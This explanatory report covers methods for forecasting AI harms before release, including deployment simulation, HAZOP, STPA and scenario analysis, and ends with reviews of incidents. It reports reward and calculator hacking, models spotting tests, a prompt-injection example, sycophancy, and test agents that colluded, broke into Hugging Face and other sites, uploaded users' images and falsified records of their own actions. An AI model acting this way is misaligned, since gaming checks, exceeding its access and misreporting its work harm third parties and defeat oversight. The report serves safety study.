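OpenAI underestimated calculator hacking even after adding it to the list of behaviours it checked for. Its simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

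To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its past conversations with users. The users' messages were then exactly right, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, probably because it ran the model through different software from the live product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software.

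Using old messages made the forecasts only slightly less accurate, which was surprising, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold if a new model can do something quite different from the old one. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to people's bank accounts, for example, few old conversations would include a request to pay a bill.

Williams and colleagues' third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above the threshold of 0.003 per cent. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found none, which fitted the hypothesis. A behaviour at the threshold would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and they assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times. Their only evidence for this assumption is the calculator case. A behaviour below the threshold could still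 happen nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

The audit looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception. Honest but dangerous advice about medicines might not have counted.

Auditing real conversations after release can also find harmful replies that no user has reported. The detection lag then depends on how soon the developer runs the audit. For GPT-5.4, the conversations ended on 26 March, and the team first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

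### Tests that look like ordinary use

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests. It often recognised the conventional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

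Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies for unprompted discussion of how it was being overseen or judged. Such discussion appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to that in real use.

This is one of the method's clearest advantages. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists making tests resemble real use among its remedies. The approach may not work equally well everywhere. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error, can make a model suspect it is being tested, in real use as well as in simulation.

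Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent might read a file, change it, run a program and then use the result to decide what to do next. The developer can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues' solution was to have another model make up the tools' responses. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The model simulating the tools had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them.

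To check how realistic the simulation was, Williams and colleagues showed another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated transcript 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The judging model was based on GPT-5.4, and a better one might still tell the transcripts apart. But when they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, which is stronger evidence that the simulation was realistic.

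### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the main experiment because they can't read its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the forecasts were right about which would do better in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

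WildChat's conversations are two or three years old, but they predict a model's behaviour in use better than one might expect. In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that they even brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. An outside researcher with access to the model could perhaps have found the hacking, but only by running the model and looking for something odd.

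WildChat was much less useful for predicting behaviour involving tools and long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's scores may also depend largely on ordinary failures.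 They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Another judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

In both lines of research, the people who invented the method also tested it, mostly on their own company's models. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication or detailed published criticism of deployment simulation. Outsiders could run the WildChat test themselves, but they would need OpenAI to provide the real rates for comparison.

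OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in July, forecasts that GPT-5.6 will produce about 40 per cent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 per cent fewer bad responses about mental health. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the simulation has become more realistic, but predicting a new model's behaviour is harder than reproducing an old one's.

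OpenAI should also have been able to check the forecasts made for GPT-5.5 in the same report. It writes that it had changed the simulation too much since then for a fair check, and that it will make such checks a priority in future. The improvements were probably worth making, but a forecast is much less useful if nobody checks it. A developer that keeps improving its method will therefore have to keep the old version long enough to score its forecasts.

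Even a well-checked forecast leaves out the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for rare but severe harms. Its researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That could make a rare failure easier to find, if someone can guess which conversations to sample.

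## Expert judgement and structured searches for hazards

Guessing where a rare failure might occur takes human judgement, and for a new kind of product there may be little else to rely on. Engineers had the same difficulty with chemical plants and aircraft that nobody had built yet, so they developed procedures that make people consider possibilities they would otherwise skip.

Suppose a company that rents out and repairs boilers wants an AI agent to run its inbox. The agent will read incoming mail, look up customers' records, answer simple questions, book engineers and delete spam. Every evening it will write a summary for the office manager. The company has never used such an agent, so its staff have to think of the hazards themselves.

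### Guidewords

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could depart from what it is meant to do. A small team works through the system one step at a time, writes down what each step is meant to do, and combines that with each word on a fixed list of guidewords. In a chemical plant, combining "no" with "coolant flows into the tank" gives "no coolant flows into the tank". The team then asks what could cause this and what would happen next. Ziosi and colleagues give "no", "more" and "less" as examples of guidewords, and many teams also use "late" and "other than".

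For the step "the agent answers the customer's message", the boiler company might write this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no answer | The agent takes "funny smell near boiler" for spam | A gas leak goes unrepaired |
| More | The answer reaches too many people | The agent replies to everyone copied in | Strangers learn when the house will be empty |
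| Less | The answer leaves something out | The agent shortens the safety instructions | The customer relights a faulty boiler |
| Late | The answer comes the next day | The agent waits for a record that won't load | The family spends a night with the leak |
| Other than | The agent does something else | The message contains hidden instructions to the agent | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger |

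The cause in the last row is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. The team got to spam filters and gas leaks by considering the word "no", so nobody had to be worried about them before the meeting, although the team did need to know something about boilers.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the complexity, generality and non-linear interactions of frontier systems strain techniques like this. One reason is the number of combinations. If the agent has six possible actions and the team uses seven guidewords, there are 42 deviations to discuss, which is perhaps a day's work. If the team also considers one deviation followed by another, there are 42 × 42, or 1,764, pairs. The agent also chooses its own next step, so the team has no fixed sequence to work through.

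Guidewords also miss harms that involve no deviation. Suppose the agent handles every complaint about leaks correctly, but the office manager no longer reads them herself and so doesn't notice that most concern the same model of boiler.

### Working backward from a harm

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that AI companies could use. The ten include the fishbone method but not HAZOP. A team using the fishbone method writes a harm at one end of a line, like the head of a fish, and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and management. Along each bone, the team keeps asking why until the answers stop being useful.

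The boiler company could put "a criminal has our customer list" at the head of its fishbone diagram. On the equipment bone, it could write that the agent sent the list because an incoming email told it to, and that the agent receives the company's instructions and strangers' emails as one stream of text. On the management bone, it could write that the agent was able to open the list because it was using the office manager's account. The agent was using her account because the IT department takes three weeks to set up a restricted one, a delay that no test of the model would have revealed.

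Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies also use the method when planning tests of a dangerous model, which might, for example, talk a researcher out of shutting it down or act during a change of shift when nobody is watching. They think the categories and repeated questions make people less likely to miss a cause than in ordinary brainstorming, and the method takes little time.

Fishbone diagrams run in straight lines from cause to effect, so they leave out feedback loops such as competition between AI companies. If the team forgets a category of causes, it will also miss the causes in that category. Koessler and Schuett add that the method sometimes only arranges what people already know. It also has to start from a harm, so it is better at finding new routes to a listed risk than at finding unlisted risks. A team could use guidewords to think of a gas leak and then a fishbone diagram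 to work out how it might happen.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is for systems whose parts can cause an accident together even though none of them has failed. For the inbox, the main steps would go like this:

1. The team sets the boundary of the system and names the losses it wants to prevent. The system here consists of the manager, the agent and the mailbox, and one loss is a customer's injury from a faulty boiler.
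2. It describes the hazardous states that could lead to a loss and turns each into a constraint. If the hazard is "no human knows about a report of danger", the constraint is "a human sees every report of danger within ten minutes".
3. It draws who controls what, and how each controller finds out what is going on. The manager controls the agent through instructions and an off switch. She learns about the mailbox from the evening summary.
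4. It goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. Someone might fail to act, act in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For example, the manager might leave the agent running after it has deleted a report of a gas leak. She might also switch it off on Friday, so that nobody reads the mail until Monday.
5. It asks how each unsafe action could come about, and adds constraints to prevent it.

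The drawing from step 3 shows why the manager might leave the agent running. She relies on a summary the agent writes. If the agent mistook the report for spam, the summary will probably omit it, and she will have no reason to intervene. The remedy is to give her a source of information that doesn't depend on the agent, such as an alarm that goes off whenever a message contains the word "gas".

Koessler and Schuett give a similar example from aircraft brakes. The wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, which gives two separate controllers the same wrong information.

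Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to be most helpful for keeping control of AI systems, rather than for giving them the right goals. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, but others dispute this, and it may just find different ones. STPA also takes a long time to learn and has no standard procedure, so Koessler and Schuett would start with something simpler and keep STPA for complicated problems.

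STPA suits the boiler company better than the model's developer. Koessler and Schuett say the system being analysed should include only parts over which the organisation has some control. The boiler company can include its manager and its mailbox, but the developer probably doesn't know that either exists. The developer could instead analyse an imaginary customer or, as Koessler and Schuett intend, its own training and testing.

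Most of the hazards in this example came from the agent's surroundings, such as its account and the evening summary. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do. The frameworks cover less systematically what a model has access to and where people use it.

### Lists that look complete

Teams can also start from a list of risks that other people have thought of, and a well-organised list can suggest new ones. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid in which researchers at Google DeepMind combined technical reasons why an AI system might pursue the wrong goals with ways this might lead to catastrophe. Two of the six boxes were empty. Researchers can investigate whether an empty box is a risk that nobody has written about or a combination that can't happen.

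People can mistake a long, tidy list of risks for a complete one, which Koessler and Schuett say is rarely possible in practice. They advise companies to keep at least two different classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), begun at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), may be the largest attempt to bring such lists together. Its team searched academic databases for classifications of AI risk, asked their authors to suggest others, and checked both the works these cited and the works that cited them. This produced 43 documents, and the team had added 22 more by March 2025. From these 65 they copied out 1,612 risks, with quotations and page numbers. They then sorted the risks by cause and subject, adjusting the categories whenever a risk did not fit.

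One thing they recorded was when each risk was supposed to occur:

| Timing, as the original document presented it | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 13% |
| After deployment | 62% |
| Not clearly stated | 25% |

These figures describe when a harm would happen, not when somebody could have thought of it, so they don't show that most AI risks can be discovered only after release. People had already written down all 1,612 risks, including the thousand or so placed after deployment. The figures also count descriptions in documents and don't measure how likely or how serious any of the risks are.

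The repository gives better evidence of how incomplete a single list can be. Slattery and colleagues divided the risks into 24 subdomains. The average document mentioned only 8 of them, and the broadest mentioned 19. Only about 5 per cent of documents, or about 3 of the 65, discussed risks from several AI systems interacting. Someone who picked ten documents at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing on the subject. That would be a serious gap for the boiler company, whose agent will soon be corresponding with its customers' agents.

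Combining the lists fills such gaps, but only with risks that at least one author had thought of. Some subdomains, such as "Lack of capability or robustness", are also too broad to show a tester what to look for.

### Risks that someone could have explained

A risk missing from a company's list may still be familiar to somebody else. Wisakanto and colleagues make room for this in a matrix that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it. With examples from the boiler company, it looks like this:

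| | The company is aware of the risk | The company is not aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | The agent sometimes misreads dates, and staff have measured how often | A security specialist could explain prompt injection, but nobody invited her to the meeting |
| Not understood | The next version of the model will behave differently, but nobody can say how | Nobody has thought of the harm, and nobody could yet explain it |

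Prompt injection would be missing from this company's list of risks, although a conversation with the specialist would have been enough to identify it. For such cases, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend rigorous testing, monitoring after release and critical reviews of assumptions. For harms that nobody is aware of or understands, they suggest repeated assessments and an ample margin in the risk estimate.

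The matrix is part of Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate the probability of each. In the adaptation, assessors begin with an AI system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace paths forward from these aspects to possible harms, and backward from harms to the aspects that could cause them.

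Since AI has no long record of failures, the assessors choose broad bands instead of exact probabilities. They might decide that the chance of losing the customer list is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and that the loss would cost between £100,000 and £1 million. The expected loss is then between £100 and £10,000 a year. Even a range this wide can guide some decisions. If a restricted account for the agent costs £50 a year and would prevent the loss, it is worth having even at the bottom of the range.

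Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Wide bands reduce that problem, as long as nobody replaces them with their midpoints. But the edges of a band are still judgements, and the true figure may lie outside them.

### Writing disasters for underwriters

Bands can be assigned only to harms that someone has already listed. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the set of possible disasters the catastrophic event space. They consider the central limitation of current risk analysis for frontier AI to be its inability to fill in that space. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, which Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

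Carpenter and colleagues build their proposal on a US federal terrorism insurance programme, under which insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. One scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at a stated time and with a stated wind. Under the proposal, an agency would continually write scenarios like this about AI. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate each one's probability and cost. The agency would add the results to a running total and publish them.

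For email agents, a writer might imagine 40,000 companies whose agents all run on the same model. On a Friday evening, each company receives an email telling its agent to forward it to everyone in the address book and then delete all unpaid invoices. An underwriter would want to know how many of the companies keep copies of their invoices, and how long they could survive without being paid. These questions might also reveal that the story is wrong, or that something worse could happen.

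Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each scenario moves an event from the unknown class to the imagined one. In their model, if a type of event happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, the expected loss is *λ* × *ξ* a year. The agency's total covers both observed and imagined events. An analyst who doesn't speculate counts the observed events, but notices an imagined one only with probability *π*. On average, this analyst's total is therefore too low by

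(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

for each type of imagined event.

Suppose that known types of disaster cost £5 million a year on average, and that underwriters estimate the invoice attack would happen once in 200 years and cost £4 billion. The attack adds £20 million a year, so the agency's total is £25 million. With *π* at 0.25, the other analyst would on average count only a quarter of that £20 million and arrive at £10 million, which is £15 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues also show that speculation helps most in its early rounds, and helps less if ordinary analysts would have thought of the scenarios anyway.

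This result arises partly because they measure the other analyst's error against the agency's own estimate. They allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume that these average out to zero. If the underwriters had made the invoice attack look ten times as likely as it was, the true total would be £7 million, and the analyst who never speculated would be much closer to it than the agency.

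The terrorism exercise supports the proposal more strongly on estimating losses than on estimating probabilities. In the exercise, insurers mainly estimate their own losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover near that street corner. They have no comparable records for estimating the probability of the attack.

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but often more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people may judge a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it, even though that is logically impossible. This is a difficulty for Carpenter and colleagues, who want richly detailed stories and hope that pricing them will also restrain exaggerated fears. Underwriters would do better to price the whole class of events that a story represents, although somebody then has to decide where each class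 ends and make sure that no two overlap.

Even a perfect total would leave out events that no one knows about. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident about those they have not imagined. A long list of scenarios, like a long list of risks, can look complete when it isn't.

### How well experts do

A group looking for hazards should work differently from one estimating them. A hazard gets onto the list if just one person notices it. If ten experts each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent. If they have the same training and tend to miss the same things, the chance could be little better than 20 per cent. This is a good argument for varied panels, but it rests on arithmetic and an assumption about people, not on an experiment. Adding a language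 model to the panel would help only if its output included hazards the others missed.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique for estimating probabilities. Experts answer questions separately and give their reasons. An organiser shares the answers without names, and the experts can then revise their own. This usually continues for two to four rounds. Koessler and Schuett report that for known quantities and near-term forecasts, the technique is usually more accurate than averaging separate opinions or holding an unstructured discussion. Its tendency to produce consensus is less desirable in a search for hazards, because an unusual answer from one expert may be the valuable one.

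They found only one study of the technique's long-term accuracy, which followed forecasts about the American mental health profession over 30 years. The experts correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen, and their timing for these was accurate to within about one to five years. Someone tossing a coin would do as well less than 2 per cent of the time, though this is a weak comparison if some of the answers were obvious. The organisers had supplied all 18 scenarios, so the study shows that experts can judge listed possibilities fairly well but does not test which ones they would have missed if they had written the list themselves.

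Experts' forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than their forecasts of harm. If an expert predicts that a model will solve half of a set of problems by next June, anyone can check the result then. Harm also depends on what people do with the model, and a good warning may prevent the harm and make the forecast look wrong. An expert with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting injuries.

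Some forecasts of harm can never be fully checked. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure between AI companies. OpenAI could either delay the release or not, so nobody could observe both outcomes and compare them.

Experiments can provide some evidence of whether a model's capabilities would lead to harm. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. This result is better evidence about harm than a score on a biology exam, but models have improved a lot since. The organisers also chose the harm in advance, so the study could not answer Carpenter and colleagues' question of whether the same teams might later have found other ways to use a model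 for mass harm.

Some techniques have hardly been validated. Koessler and Schuett write that there is little evidence that the futures people develop in scenario analysis occur. They found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. Their review is from 2023, but in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still considered the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI underexplored. Carpenter and colleagues support dark speculation with a mathematical model and examples rather than a trial.

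A trial of hazard-finding methods would not have to be expensive. Researchers could give several teams a description of an AI system as it was before release, and have some teams use guidewords, some use a language model, and some discuss the system without either. The researchers would then count how many of the harms that later came to light each team had described specifically enough to act on. They would also have to count false alarms, since a team that listed 5,000 hazards would probably find most of the real ones, but its list would be too long to use. The hardest part might be choosing the systems, because people remember famous failures and a language model may have been trained on accounts of them.

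## Cases in which the risk was recognised afterwards

Famous failures are a poor sample of AI risks, but developers tend to document them best. A few accounts are detailed enough to compare the cases by what the developer had tested, what it missed, who noticed the problem, how long that took, and whether anyone had described this type of harm before.

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, partly because it has published so much about them. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that other companies have had fewer.

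### An update that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have praised a user's furious resignation letter as brave and encouraged them to send it.

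OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. The safety tests mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't describe someone with a resignation letter. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which they call a vibe check. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

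OpenAI had favourable figures for the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later it called the release the wrong decision.

The users' response was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the signals that OpenAI used to reward good answers in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures OpenAI used in trials with users, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on that measure even if it had other faults.

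Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which is harder to test.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. This was very quick compared with the later cases. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the new version.

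OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not turned any of this into a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI also writes that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery could do more harm to these users than to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

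### A hacking test that reached another company

Many of the cases from 2026 involve agents that developers were still training or testing. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents on computers it had tried to isolate, and switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents exploited weaknesses in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

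OpenAI described the incident on 26 August in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings the same day. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, though OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

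Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

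OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. The dates below come from its blog post and from the technical report, where OpenAI describes the alerts in more detail.

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and a message board grew from this.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been.
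- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed after the agents had overloaded a shared service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
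- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **19 and 20 July:** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

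OpenAI already had a system that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because it applies to the late-August version, and by then OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

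Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether OpenAI should have recognised the risk sooner. They spent six days at the company and looked mainly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not cover the warning signs from training or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings. The answer therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account, in which the company acknowledges several mistakes it could more easily have left out.

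Much of this behaviour was familiar. Reward hacking goes back at least ten years, to an OpenAI agent that circled in a boat-racing game to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. The Decoder reports that METR had also recently documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. The scale of the cooperation was new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of agents mounting an unauthorised attack. Few of the lists in Slattery and colleagues' repository covered interactions between AI systems.

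Other companies soon reported similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), they happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

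OpenAI describes another misconfigured test, run by an outside company called Irregular, in which an OpenAI model broke into a website. Irregular has told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment. When developers share a testing environment, a single failure in it may cause several incidents.

In all these cases, the pre-deployment evaluation itself caused the harm. Testing an agent already means using it, so a developer that does its main risk assessment just before release will be too late to prevent this kind of accident.

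### What turned up in the records

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search the records of its agents' past activity for other cases. It found some, but Reuters could not establish how many there were or when they had happened (*OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*).

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened some private files as well as public ones. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said that the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. The agent was doing an ordinary research task, so its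 behaviour cannot be explained by a hacking test that encouraged it to hack.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases, saying it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, an agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the SEC confirmed no non-public information was involved. A few hours after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

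OpenAI had by then contacted dozens of organisations. It also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and uploaded it to an image-hosting site, where anyone with the link could open it. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. OpenAI acknowledged that this agreement did not cover uploading their images to other companies' websites.

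Outsiders found some cases. In early September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026), but only after the first Reuters story (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, then searched the web for similar traces and found more affected sites (Fortune, 2026).

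OpenAI may have known about the wiki for months. A letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a suggestion by the researchers that the company found out by June and cut off the agents' access. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the activity as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented. That supports the view that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. It also suggests that foresight can have a drawback, since staff may set aside a familiar problem when an unfamiliar one would have alarmed them.

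Records can be hard to review accurately even after the event. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to read, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to other AI agents, using computing worth about $400,000. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to say clearly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

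The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small falsifications that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out that they had missed others.

### How long recognition took

| Case | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Detection lag | When it told outsiders |
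|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 2–3 days | By 2 May |
| Message board at OpenAI | From 12 May 2026 | Late May, by one team | About 2 weeks | August |
| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days | 20–21 July |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Up to 4 months | By 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 54 days | 10 September |
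| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | By June, researchers suggest | Unknown | 5 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | The same day | About 15 minutes | By 25 September |

In the last row's case, a monitor was already running. According to Mediafax, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a person began to review it within another three minutes. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

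Recognising an event does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The staff who received the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board, but let the test continue. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The run on 20 September lasted about five times that long, though its alert may not have been one of the most severe.

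Outsiders can learn of an incident even later than the developer does. Australia's government heard about the Medicare case 30 days after OpenAI found it and 84 days after it happened. A developer may want time to investigate before disclosing an incident, but during those weeks the portal's owner could not carry out its own checks.

The table can include only events that have already been found, so recent months will always seem to have short lags. An event on 1 September that took as long to find as the Medicare case would not come to light until 25 October. The short lags at the bottom of the table therefore don't establish that detection has become much faster. The 15-minute lag also applies only to the case that the monitor caught properly. When OpenAI looked further, it found earlier cases of the same kind that the monitor had rated as less severe than it should have.

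### Sorting the cases

OpenAI misjudged the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. It underestimated how likely the behaviour was, and perhaps also how much it mattered to people who wanted personal advice. A tester could have known what to look for, because OpenAI had already written that its models should avoid sycophancy, and it began adding tests for it straight after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

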